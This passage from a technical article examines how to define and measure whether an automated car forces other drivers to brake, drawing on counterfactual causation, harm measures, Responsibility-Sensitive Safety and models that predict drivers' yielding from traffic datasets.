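This calculation goes further than an interventional prediction because it concerns one particular driver and keeps that driver's preferred gap the same. Nobody can observe that driver both with and without the lane change. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain in *Counterfactual harm* that calculating such quantities therefore requires a causal model as well as data.

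Even a perfect experiment would leave some doubt about whether a lane change made a particular driver brake. Suppose researchers choose at random which drivers to cut in on, and 40 in 100 brake sharply when a car cuts in, compared with 10 in 100 when none does. At most 10 of the 40 would have braked sharply anyway. So for any one of the 40, the probability that the lane change was necessary for the braking is between 75% and 100%, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range. The probability is even harder to determine from recorded traffic, because nobody assigned the lane changes at random.

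Halpern also restricts his definition to models without feedback, but two drivers react to each other continuously. The usual solution is to use separate variables for each moment, so that one car's position now affects the other's braking a moment later. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, extends structural causal models to interacting vehicles in this way and uses counterfactual simulation to test whether one driver's action was necessary for another's.

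### Cautious, kind and obstructive drivers

Suppose the driver 30 m behind at 31 m/s, with no queue ahead, is nervous and brakes at 4 m/s² when 1.3 m/s² would preserve a 10 m gap. Without the lane change, the driver would not have braked, so the lane change caused all 4 m/s². The driver's nervousness is also a but-for cause of the braking above 1.3 m/s². Likewise, in Halpern's example of a forest fire that needs both lightning and a dropped match, both count as causes, so causation is not a fixed quantity to divide between the parties.

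A planner can't identify nervous drivers in advance, but it can account for them by predicting more braking than its move strictly requires. Regulation 157 limits only the required braking. Counting the extra braking toward the limit would be more considerate, but the standard would then depend on the most timid drivers.

The kind driver, who eases off to make room, wouldn't have slowed without the indicator, so the indicator caused the slowing. But "forced" seems the wrong word, because a driver who kept going would have passed while the automated car waited. This suggests that a driver is forced to brake only if, with the automated car's behaviour unchanged, *not* braking would have led to a collision or an unacceptably small gap. By that standard, if the smallest acceptable gap is 10 m, the nervous driver was forced to brake at 1.3 m/s². The rest of that driver's braking was a choice,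 as was all of the kind driver's.

Whether an automated car forced a driver to brake depends on what the car would have done if the driver had not eased off. If it was going to move over regardless, the driver read the indicator correctly and had little choice. A car that would have waited can look identical from outside. It may be impossible to know what a human driver would have done, but engineers can rerun an automated car's software with the other vehicle holding its speed and see whether the car waits.

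The obstructive driver is 46 m behind when the indicator comes on, and accelerates at 1 m/s² to close the gap. Two seconds later, the driver is 32 m behind and travelling at 33 m/s. If the automated car moves over now, the driver has to brake at 2.3 m/s² to stay 10 m behind it. Had the driver kept to a steady 31 m/s, the gap would have been 34 m and the braking 1.0 m/s². The lane change is a but-for cause of all 2.3 m/s² of braking, and the driver's acceleration is a but-for cause of 1.3 m/s² of it. Regulation 157 would have allowed the lane change if the driver hadn't accelerated, but now forbids it because the required gap has risen from 33.4 m to 38.9 m. This is unfair to the automated car, but it should still wait, because it can detect that the gap is too small before it crosses the line.

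### Two cars and one gap

Suppose the automated car and a van, on opposite sides of a driver's lane, start drifting towards the same gap at the same moment. Both turn back to avoid each other, but the driver has already braked at 3 m/s². Under the but-for test, neither vehicle caused the braking, because the driver would have braked just as hard for the other one alone.

More commonly, the automated car takes the gap that the van was about to take, and the van stays out. If the automated car had waited, the van would have gone in and the driver would have braked just as hard. Under the but-for test, the automated car therefore did not force the driver to brake, even though it was the only vehicle that moved in front of the driver.

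Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause", meaning the cause of a particular event, to handle such cases. In Halpern's modified version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. Both must have happened. There must be some set of other variables W such that, if one holds them at the values they actually had and changes X, the outcome disappears. And X must include nothing superfluous. In symbols, the middle condition is

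[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬outcome

where x′ is a different value of X and w is the value W really had.

In the example where the van stayed out of the lane, W is "the van enters the lane", which was false. If W stays false and the automated car doesn't change lanes, nobody is in front of the driver, so the driver doesn't brake. The automated car therefore caused the braking. The van's intention to move over did not, because no choice of W makes the braking depend on that intention.

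When both vehicles drift in at once, the modified definition treats the two movements together as the cause and each one as part of it. The original definition, in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, allows one to suppose that the van didn't drift in, even though it did, so each movement counts as a cause by itself. The modified definition also counts each movement as a cause by itself if the model has extra variables recording whether the driver braked for the car, the van or both.

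One objection is that whoever builds the model can choose the verdict. Halpern and Pearl accept that C can cause E in one model but not in a closely related one. Halpern also knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) still describes considerable disagreement among researchers. The best reply is that an explicit model at least shows what people disagree about, such as whether it matters which vehicle the driver was reacting to.

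The but-for test is reasonable for a planner when the van is certain to take the gap, because waiting would not spare the driver any braking. But in dense traffic there is nearly always another vehicle that might take the gap, so a planner using only this test could count almost any cut-in as causing no braking. If two automated cars each applied the test to the other, both would cut in, and each would calculate its own share of the driver's braking as zero.

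### Compared with what?

The do-operator replaces the automated car's move with an alternative that someone has to choose. The three obvious choices are that the car is absent, stays in its lane, or takes its most considerate option. The table applies them to three situations, assuming in the last two that the driver behind keeps a 10 m gap.

| Situation | Actual braking | Caused, against car absent | Caused, against car staying in lane | Caused, against most considerate option |
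|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change with a queue ahead; the car could have waited | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lane change because the car's own lane is ending | 1.3 m/s² | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| No lane change; the car holds 25 m/s and a driver comes up behind at 31 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the last two rows, the most considerate option is to speed up to 28 m/s first, so the driver behind only needs to brake at about 0.6 m/s².

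A baseline in which the automated car is absent penalizes the car for being on the road at all, because an absent car can't disturb other drivers. A car travelling at a reasonable speed in its own lane gets the same score as one that cuts in. This baseline's advantage is that it is easy to simulate.

If the baseline for judging a car's action is staying in lane, a car that dawdles in its lane counts as causing nothing. Staying in lane is not a neutral baseline, because a moving car has no neutral option. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, point out that everyone in a traffic scene must be doing something at every instant, and that standing still is fine in a supermarket aisle but not in a fast lane. They therefore compare each action with the one people would expect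 given the norms of the situation.

Changing that expectation can change how an action is classified. In one of their simulations, an agent heading towards two others slows down without turning. If the norm is to hold one's course, this is courteous. If the norm is for everyone to move left, it is courteous to one of the two agents and assertive towards the other.

Comparing the car's action with the most considerate option measures avoidable braking, which is close to what Germany's StVO forbids. This comparison is also the hardest to define. The most considerate option might be to stay parked, so a designer has to specify which alternatives count and how much delay the car should accept. The measure also depends on the car's abilities. A sluggish car that can't reach 28 m/s has fewer considerate options, so the same action causes less avoidable braking.

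### Cause, harm and blame

Blame depends on what the car caused, what information its designers or software could have had, and why the car acted. George and colleagues treat causal responsibility as one necessary condition for blame or legal liability, and leave knowledge and motive to a separate inquiry.

Harm is different again, because it requires that somebody ends up worse off. The kind driver who eases off may be content, and so unharmed. If the automated car brakes for a child in the road and the driver behind is shaken, that driver is harmed but the car is not to blame. A reckless cut-in in front of someone already braking hard for an exit causes no extra braking and does no harm, but still deserves criticism. A training penalty based only on caused braking would not apply to this cut-in, so it would not teach the policy to avoid such cut-ins.

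### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal model of fault in driving concerns collisions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into calculations, starting from common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. Its minimum safe distance between two cars travelling the same way is

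d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes the worst within limits: the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max, while the rear car accelerates at up to a until its driver responds, then brakes at b_min or more.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. For illustration, take a response time of 1 second, a = 1, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s². With the automated car in front at 25 m/s and the car behind at 31 m/s, the safe distance is about 95 m, nearly three times the 33.4 m in Regulation 157. The distance falls to 82 m if b_max is 6 m/s², and rises to 134 m if the front car could stop instantly. Normal traffic soon becomes impossible under cautious assumptions about braking, as Shalev-Shwartz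 and colleagues acknowledge.

A situation is dangerous under RSS only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The duty to respond depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If the automated car drifts across from 30 m ahead, the lengthways distance is already too short, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. The automated car must then stop moving sideways, and the driver behind, who is going straight, doesn't have to respond. If it moves over from 100 m ahead, the lengthways distance is still safe when it enters the lane. Within a second, the gap shrinks below the safe distance of 95 m, and the driver behind must brake. RSS thus specifies when responsibility passes from the driver changing lanes to the one behind, which the Vienna Convention leaves open.

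The proof that RSS prevents collisions works by induction. It starts from a safe situation and shows that if the situation becomes dangerous, the required responses keep the cars apart until it is safe again. The result for multi-lane roads assumes that every car, including those with human drivers, always responds properly. It also assumes that the chosen values for response time and braking hold, and that the car perceives the others correctly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every logical step, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions for movement along the lane. This makes an error in the mathematics unlikely, but a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds still violates the assumption that every car responds properly.

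RSS does not try to prevent forced braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that being careful means never affecting other road users. A car following that rule would change lanes only if everyone else could continue uninterrupted, which they consider over-cautious for most societies because the car would block traffic. At a T-junction, they would let a car without priority pull out as long as the one with priority can stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says RSS requires cars to avoid aggressive driving but permits them to drive assertively. A British driving examiner might well record a fault for some of what RSS permits.

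George and colleagues object that RSS assigns responsibility without considering causation. Under RSS, a car that departs from its prescribed response is responsible for a collision that follows, even if the departure helped other road users. RSS can be defended as serving a narrower purpose. A planner can check its rules one vehicle at a time, without modelling what anyone would otherwise have done, and the responses required towards different vehicles never conflict. That makes RSS a reasonable constraint for preventing crashes, but a planner that follows it can still choose a lane change that makes someone brake over one that doesn't.

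### Harm as a worse outcome than the alternative

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action. The harm from an action, given what happened, is

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U measures how good an outcome is for that person. The average covers what might have happened under the default, weighted by probability in light of what did happen. If U is simply minus the driver's braking and the default is to stay in lane, the lane change with a queue ahead did 3 − 2 = 1 unit of harm.

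The "max" stops benefits from cancelling harms. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but 10% of all patients given the second treatment are killed by it and would have lived without it.

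The formula has a similar effect in traffic when it is applied to each driver separately. Suppose a lane change makes one driver brake 2 m/s² harder and lets another, in the lane the car has left, brake 2 m/s² less. Total braking is unchanged, but an agent that maximises U − λ × harm, with λ above zero, would stay in its lane. Whether it should is debatable, because the driver behind it then has to brake, and that braking is excluded from the harm only because staying in lane is the default.

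Some training objectives depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, and ignore what would have happened otherwise. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, for every such objective there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes it favour needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative does less harm and has at least as good an expected outcome. In one of the paper's examples, an investment assistant has an objective that penalises variable returns. The objective doesn't separate losses the assistant caused from losses the market caused, so the assistant reduces or cancels its client's investment and passes up a trade that would certainly have made money. A penalty for all nearby braking fails in much the same way. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur on real roads.

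Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm by comparison with a default action, because an agent that takes the default action can then never do harm. But a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has plainly harmed the patient. Similarly, if the default for an automated car is to stay in lane at a steady speed, then under this definition the car can't harm anyone by doing so, even if a long line of drivers builds up behind it.

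Their own definition replaces the default action with a default level of wellbeing, which represents what people are entitled to expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause, in Halpern's sense, of a worse outcome instead of a better one. For example, failing to tip a waiter is harmful where waiters depend on tips, but not where nobody expects one. Similarly, the driver who braked at 3 m/s² instead of 2 was harmed if drivers with priority are entitled not to brake at all, but not if they are entitled only not to brake harder than 3 m/s².

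Beckers and colleagues also distinguish harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. For example, an automated car might swerve around a stationary vehicle and make a driver in the next lane brake hard. If it hadn't swerved, it would have crashed and thrown wreckage into that driver's path. If we hold fixed the fact that no wreckage appeared, the swerve caused the hard braking and so did harm, but not strict harm, because the driver would otherwise have hit the wreckage. If the car could also have stopped in time and the model includes that option, the harm becomes strict. In their own example, a car injures its occupant by steering into a fence to avoid a worse crash, and resolving the dispute depends on whether alerting the occupant was an option.

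Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that it is too slow to compute except in small models. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes to involve only a few variables. That is plausible for an inquiry into a single incident, but less so for a planner comparing many possible paths several times a second. Nearly any verdict is also possible, depending on who sets the default level. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because it shows where people disagree, but for an automated vehicle, someone must settle the disagreement before it sets off.

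### Responsibility as lost options

George and colleagues measure something else, how far one road user's action reduces the options open to another. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced the measure in a grid world, where agents move between squares, and the 2025 paper extends it to continuous movement. An option is feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision within a set time. If V is the size of the feasible set, the score is

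(V if the car does what is expected − V given what it does) / V if the car does what is expected

limited to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the action was assertive and a negative one that it was courteous.

To simplify, suppose the driver behind can only choose a steady acceleration between −8 and +2 m/s², a range of 10. If the automated car stays in its lane as expected, every acceleration in that range is feasible. If it moves into the driver's lane 30 m ahead, the driver must brake at more than 0.33 m/s² to avoid a collision within six seconds. The feasible range shrinks to about 7.7, and the score is 0.23.

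The score does not depend on what the driver behind does, so the nervous driver who brakes at 4 m/s² doesn't raise the automated car's score. The obstructive driver, who accelerates towards the car in front, gets a positive score of their own for taking away that car's option of slowing down. In one simulation of this, the car in front loses half its feasible actions. In another simulation, of two agents on crossing paths, an agent gets a courteous score for speeding up, because it is out of the way sooner, and an assertive score for slowing down.

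One weakness of the measure is that it treats all options alike. The driver probably wanted only to carry on at 31 m/s, but losing that option raises the score no more than losing any other option of the same size. If the automated car moves over just 10 m ahead, the least braking that avoids a collision rises more than fivefold, to 1.8 m/s², but the score rises only to 0.38. George and colleagues allow for other definitions of "feasible", which helps. If braking harder than 3 m/s² doesn't count as feasible, the scores become 0.47 at 30 m and 0.76 at 10 m. The designer then decides how much braking is acceptable, as the drafters of Regulation 157 did.

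The measure also shares a fault with the but-for test. When two agents each remove all of a third agent's options, both score zero, because the third would still have none if either were absent. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the responsibility of groups. Their method also produces a separate figure for how many options the third agent has left. That figure shows that the other two have jointly trapped it, but doesn't divide the responsibility between them.

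George and colleagues' calculations treat vehicles as points that can accelerate in any direction. The calculations are too slow for real-time use, so they suggest using the scores to train a faster model. A planner would also need to predict how everyone else will move, since the options left to one driver depend on the movements of all the others. In the simulations, the agent choosing an action already has the correct predictions.

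## Predicting what another driver intends

In the lane-change example, the other driver may be offering the 30 m gap or may be about to close it, and positions and speeds at a single moment aren't enough to tell which. A planner that starts a lane-change procedure because it predicts that space will appear, as Regulation 157 allows, therefore has to infer the other driver's intention from their behavior over time.

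### Learning from a driver who eases off

Suppose half of all drivers in this situation yield. Of those who yield, 60% ease off soon after the indicator comes on. Of those who don't, 20% ease off anyway, perhaps because they are about to take an exit. If the automated car detects the driver behind easing off, Bayes' rule gives

P(yield | eases off) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

In 200 such encounters, 80 drivers ease off and 60 of them yield, so seeing a driver ease off raises the probability of yielding from 50% to 75%. If the driver does not ease off, the probability falls to 33%.

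The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If only one driver in ten yields on this road, the same easing off raises the probability that the driver will yield from 10% to only 25%. If a queue is forming ahead and half of the non-yielding drivers slow down for it, a starting probability of 50% rises only to 55%.

A planner that tolerates at most a 10% chance of being wrong would still wait at 75%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 90%. Repeated readings add less than that, because a driver who is easing off now will probably still be doing so half a second later, whatever the reason. The gap also shrinks while the planner waits for evidence. A driver who eases off at 1 m/s² takes two seconds to lose 2 m/s, and by then the gap has shrunk from 30 m to 20 m.

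### Manoeuvres and goals

Early learned systems sorted other vehicles' behaviour into a fixed list of manoeuvres. *IntentNet* (Casas, Luo and Urtasun, 2021), first presented in 2018, describes a network that uses one second of lidar readings and a detailed map to predict each vehicle's path for the next three seconds. The network also gives a probability for each of eight classes: keeping lane, turning left, turning right, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, stopping or stopped, parked, and other. There is no class for yielding, so a driver who slows to let someone in is still classed as keeping lane, and one who stops to do so gets the same label as one who stops at a red light.

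The data comprised over a million frames from a lidar-equipped vehicle in several North American cities. IntentNet recognised the current manoeuvre with an average accuracy of 97.7% across the classes, but accuracy is misleading for rare events. A simpler network's accuracy on lane changes rounded to 100% even though it correctly identified none. Casas and colleagues therefore also report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a system finds most of the real lane changes and raises few false alarms. The simpler network scored 0, while IntentNet scored 50 for right lane changes and 56 for left. Without the map, IntentNet's scores fell to 18 and 24, so it relied heavily on the road layout.

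Another approach, inverse planning, infers a driver's goal by assuming that drivers behave nearly rationally. It works out a good path to each possible goal and raises the probability of the goals that best explain what the driver has done so far. If a car drifts towards an exit lane and slows, for example, the method treats leaving the motorway as more likely. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) combined this inference with a planner. In simulated urban scenes, the automated car recognised other vehicles' goals and used them to shorten its own journeys. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), an overview from the same research group, describes GRIT, a faster related method that the group evaluated on recorded traffic from four urban locations.

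Inverse planning can go wrong when the other driver reacts to something the automated car can't detect. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives the example of a hidden oncoming vehicle, which can make a car's behaviour look like evidence for the wrong goal. The paper proposes inferring the goal and the hidden vehicle together, since behaviour that fits no goal suggests that something is out of view.

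Yielding is a harder case for this approach. If drivers wanted only to reach their destinations quickly, they would have no reason to let anybody in. A system built on that assumption will therefore tend to misclassify a driver who lets someone in as one who is about to leave the motorway.

### How much a driver cares about others

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, dealt with kindness by adding it to the driver's objective. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's as an angle φ:

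utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores the other driver's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs its own reward and the other's equally. An altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss.

Suppose easing off lowers the reward of the driver behind by 2 points and raises the automated car's by 3. The driver's utility rises only if 3 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which requires φ to be above about 34°. The prosocial driver therefore makes room and the egoistic one doesn't. Schwarting and colleagues report that roughly half of people are classed as prosocial in psychological studies and 40% as individualistic. That is close to the even odds in the example above, though people may be less generous on the road than when sharing rewards in an experiment.

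To estimate the angle, the system predicts the path a driver would take at each of many candidate angles, then favours the angles whose paths lie closest to the driver's actual path. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges from NGSIM, a US government collection of recorded highway traffic. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. A model in which all drivers interact but are egoistic reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5% from that baseline. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25%, which amounts to about 13% in distance. The reward functions also came from NGSIM data, so the result doesn't establish how well the method works on other roads.

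In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane at first left too little room, and the estimated angle was egoistic. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and the estimate became more prosocial, then returned to egoistic when the driver closed up after the merge. Because the angle changed twice in a few seconds, it is unlikely to measure a stable trait. It seems to summarize how the driver has just moved, which may help predict the next second or two but doesn't explain why the driver dropped back. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the highway. That could simply reflect their situation, since a driver whose lane is ending has to push in somewhere.

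The estimate also arrives late. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, it stayed uncertain until the automated car neared the end of its lane and the two vehicles began to affect each other. By then the automated car has few alternatives left.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the more basic objection that some rewards can't be separated into one driver's and the other's. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so a driver who brakes to avoid one could be selfish or generous. The measure remains in use. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) treats it as a hidden property of each driver and extends it to the average reward of all adjacent vehicles.

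### Predicting who yields before predicting paths

If a planner can predict that a driver will yield, it may not need the driver's reason. *M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a method from MIT and Tsinghua University, predicts which of two road users will go first, then predicts their paths. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded in real traffic by sensors on Waymo's vehicles, supplied 204,166 training scenes, each with 1.1 seconds of past movement and 8 seconds to predict.

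The dataset marks which road users are likely to interact but not which of them yielded, so Sun, Huang and colleagues worked out who yielded from the recorded paths. If the paths never come close, the label is "none". Otherwise, whoever reaches the point of closest approach later counts as having yielded. Once trained, M2I picks the most likely relation between two road users and forecasts several possible paths for whoever goes first, as if the other weren't there. It then forecasts the yielding road user's path for each of those paths and keeps the six most probable pairs.

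M2I predicted the relation correctly in 90.09% of validation cases. Its paths scored 0.08 in mean average precision (mAP), compared with 0.06 for the best earlier method. mAP ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method is most confident in the forecasts that turn out right. For vehicles, however, M2I's closest forecast was 5.65 m from the true position after eight seconds, farther than the earlier method's 4.08 m.

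Errors in predicting one driver carry over to predictions of the other. When M2I's predictor for yielding vehicles was given the other road user's true path, the final position in its closest forecast was off by 2.43 m. With M2I's own best guess at that path, the error was 3.49 m, slightly worse than the 3.45 m it got by ignoring the other road user. An automated car doesn't have to predict its own plan, but a forecast conditional on that plan can exaggerate how readily others yield.

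The labels are a bigger problem for the rule against forcing others to brake. This definition counts drivers as having "yielded" whether they made room voluntarily, braked hard because a car cut in, or were always going to arrive later. A planner that went whenever yielding was likely would treat drivers it was about to force to brake as if they had agreed to let it in. To help a planner drive courteously, the labels would have to separate drivers who slowed before they had to from those who had no choice.

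### When both drivers are guessing

M2I also assumes that influence runs one way, from whoever goes first to whoever yields. *Anticipating others' behavior on the road* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT news article, gives a case M2I can't handle, in which two cars at a four-way stop both nudge forward because neither driver is sure who should yield. Each driver's intention depends on a guess about the other's, which depends on a guess about the first driver's guess, and so on.

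Game theory ends this regress by assuming a particular kind of solution. The table gives invented scores for the lane change, first for the automated car and then for the driver behind. The automated car loses 7 points if it waits, as in the earlier example, the driver loses 2 by easing off, and each loses 20 in a near-collision.

| | Driver eases off | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car moves over | 0, −2 | −20, −20 |
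| Automated car waits | −7, −2 | −7, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the automated car moves over and the driver eases off. In the other, the automated car waits and the driver holds speed. The mathematics doesn't determine which will happen, and if each side expects a different one, either they nearly collide or the driver slows for a car that stays in its lane.

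A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by having one side, the leader, choose first. If the automated car leads, it moves over, because the other driver's best response is to slow down. If the other driver leads, the automated car waits. The choice of leader therefore determines who gives way, and an automated car designed always to lead will force other drivers to brake. In a lane change, right-of-way rules suggest making the other driver the leader.

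Schwarting and colleagues note that the Stackelberg model suits a four-way stop, where cars go in order of arrival, but that much traffic has no clear leader. They therefore compute a Nash equilibrium by turning the drivers' linked problems into a single one that a computer can solve quickly. The solution is only local, so if there are two equilibria, the calculation may find one that the human driver doesn't have in mind.

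In *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, Wang, Ren and colleagues describe an automated car that estimates both how aggressive the other driver is and how aggressive that driver believes the car to be. For each combination of the two, the car computes the equilibria and predicts the driver's next action. It then keeps the combinations whose predictions match what the driver did. The method stops at this layer of beliefs about beliefs because it assumes that both sides plan by picking at random among the equilibria they can see.

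In one simulation at a junction, an automated car that assumed the other driver knew its intention recognised an aggressive driver late and had to brake hard. A version with an extra layer of guessing recognised the aggression sooner and yielded. Another simulation involved a heavy vehicle that was slow to speed up and brake. An automated car that didn't account for this expected the vehicle could stop, misread its driver's intention, and caused a collision. All the drivers in these tests were simulated, so it remains unclear how many layers of guessing real drivers use.

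People also escape the regress by making their intentions obvious. Wang and colleagues' review of the field recommends that automated cars give recognisable cues as well as read them, because a car that hesitates between yielding and passing confuses other road users.

### Results on current benchmarks

Waymo runs a competition in predicting the joint movements of two interacting road users. Each entry submits up to six joint forecasts per scene. The table compares M2I, as listed in *JAM* (2025), with the two leading entries of 2025. The errors are for the closest forecast, and a miss means that no forecast came within a set tolerance. M2I's mAP is higher here than the 0.08 above because the benchmark also averages in shorter forecasts. Waymo updated its measures in 2024, so the comparison across years is rough.

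| Method | Misses | Average error | Final error | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2I, 2022 | 55% | 1.35 m | 2.83 m | 0.12 |
| IMPACT, 2025 | 43% | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 0.27 |
| Parallel ModeSeq, 2025 | 38% | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 0.29 |

*Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) won with a network that produces its six forecasts one after another, each taking account of the earlier ones so that it differs from them. *IMPACT* (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025) came second by predicting intentions and paths together. This is clear progress since 2022, but even the winner had no forecast close enough to what happened in more than a third of scenes. A planner also faces a harder problem than these errors suggest, because it has to act before anyone knows which of the six forecasts was best.

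Six forecasts may not include one in which the driver yields. The winning team explains why in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), a follow-up that still uses the 2025 competition to test interaction. Yielding and proceeding may both be plausible, but each recorded scene contains only one outcome, so networks that learn from such scenes often produce several near-copies of the same future. The team's training method rewards the earliest forecast in the sequence that matches the recording and lowers the confidence of the rest, which pushes them to cover other possibilities. It is hard to check whether those possibilities are realistic, because they didn't happen.

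Other benchmarks use shorter forecasts. *CogDrive* (2025) reports results on INTERACTION, a dataset recorded by drones and roadside sensors in China, Germany and the United States. Each of its roughly 40,000 sequences provides one second of observation and three seconds to predict. In the lane-change example, the cars are five seconds from contact, so a three-second forecast could end before the driver behind has decided what to do.

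### Why a small path error can hide a missing behaviour

Measures of path error can favor a prediction that matches no driver's behavior. Suppose 30% of drivers slow down at 1 m/s² for five seconds, ending up 12.5 m further back than the 70% who hold their speed, and nothing reveals in advance who will do which. A model that never predicts yielding has a root mean square error of 6.8 m. A model that predicts the average for every driver, 3.75 m back, has a lower error of 5.7 m, although no driver ends up there. A model that predicts yielding for a random 30% of drivers reproduces the actual mix of behavior but has the highest error, 8.1 m.

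Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond RMSE*, tested whether something similar happens with real models. They trained three models on NGSIM recordings from two American highways. Each used three seconds of movement to predict the next five. At five seconds, a neural network called CSP-LSTM had the smallest error, 4.5 m. The error was 5.6 m for a model that refines its forecasts to account for interactions, and 6.2 m for an inverse-planning model that predicts each vehicle separately. They then checked the predictions for specific human behaviours.

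Given how far ahead a vehicle had been, all three models reproduced almost perfectly which one reached the merging point first. The inverse-planning model did this while ignoring all other traffic, so a model can get the order right without modeling how drivers yield. The vehicle that is clearly ahead usually goes first. This may also account for much of M2I's 90%, since its labels also come from the order of arrival.

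The models did worse on "courtesy" lane changes, where a driver on the highway moves over and leaves room for someone joining. On one highway, human drivers did this more often when, five seconds before the merge, the two vehicles were due at the merging point within a second of each other. None of the models reproduced this difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the smallest path error, predicted the fewest courtesy lane changes on both highways.

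This evidence has two weaknesses. Srinivasan and colleagues looked at five time intervals on two highways and found a significant human effect in only one case, with a p-value of 0.037. Ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. They also used only each model's most likely path, so if a model gave courtesy a 30% probability, that would not count. The finding about CSP-LSTM depends less on the significance test, because people changed lanes more often than the model predicted whether or not the timing was tight. At the least, that finding means that ranking models by path error can't replace testing directly whether they predict yielding.

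### What the recordings leave out

According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), the dataset records each road user's type, position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. Entrants receive no sensor data, according to Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page. A model trained only on this data can't learn from a wave, a nod, eye contact or flashing headlights, even if the automated car has cameras that could detect them.

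How much this matters depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues report that drivers often prefer to communicate through movement, and at 31 m/s few people can make out a face in the car ahead. At a four-way stop, though, one driver may well wave the other through, and in the data that driver will seem to have yielded for no reason. Every scene in Waymo's dataset also includes one of Waymo's own vehicles, so some recorded drivers may have been reacting to a car they recognised as automated.

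Recorded tracks also don't show why a driver slowed. A driver who slowed to let another car in leaves the same track as one who was looking for an exit or had turned to speak to a child in the back seat. A model can learn that drivers who slow this way usually end up behind the car that moves over, even though only the first driver meant to make room.

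## Telling a caused reaction from a coincidence in recorded traffic

Recordings of traffic contain many moments when one car brakes soon after another. In some cases the second driver is reacting to the first car, and in others both drivers are stopping for the same red light. A model can learn to predict very accurately the second car's braking from the first car's without telling these cases apart.

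### What a conditional prediction measures

For *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Ekaterina Tolstaya and colleagues at Waymo trained a network on 19 million scenes of urban and suburban driving, about 18 years' worth. The network receives two seconds of past movement and predicts the next 15. In 95% of the training examples it also receives the true future path of one randomly chosen vehicle, so the same network can make predictions with that path (conditional) or without it (marginal).

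Comparing the two predictions gives several scores for how strongly one vehicle's path bears on another's. If A is the vehicle whose path the network receives and B is the vehicle it predicts, the score for a recorded scene is

log p(B's path | A's path) − log p(B's path)

One score for recorded traffic is positive if knowing driver A's path makes what driver B did look more likely. A planner doesn't yet know what B will do, so it needs to measure how much a proposed path for A changes the whole forecast for B. Averaging that change over the paths A might take gives the mutual information between the two futures, which is used as an "interactivity score". Mutual information is the same in both directions, so a high score can't show which driver reacted to the other.

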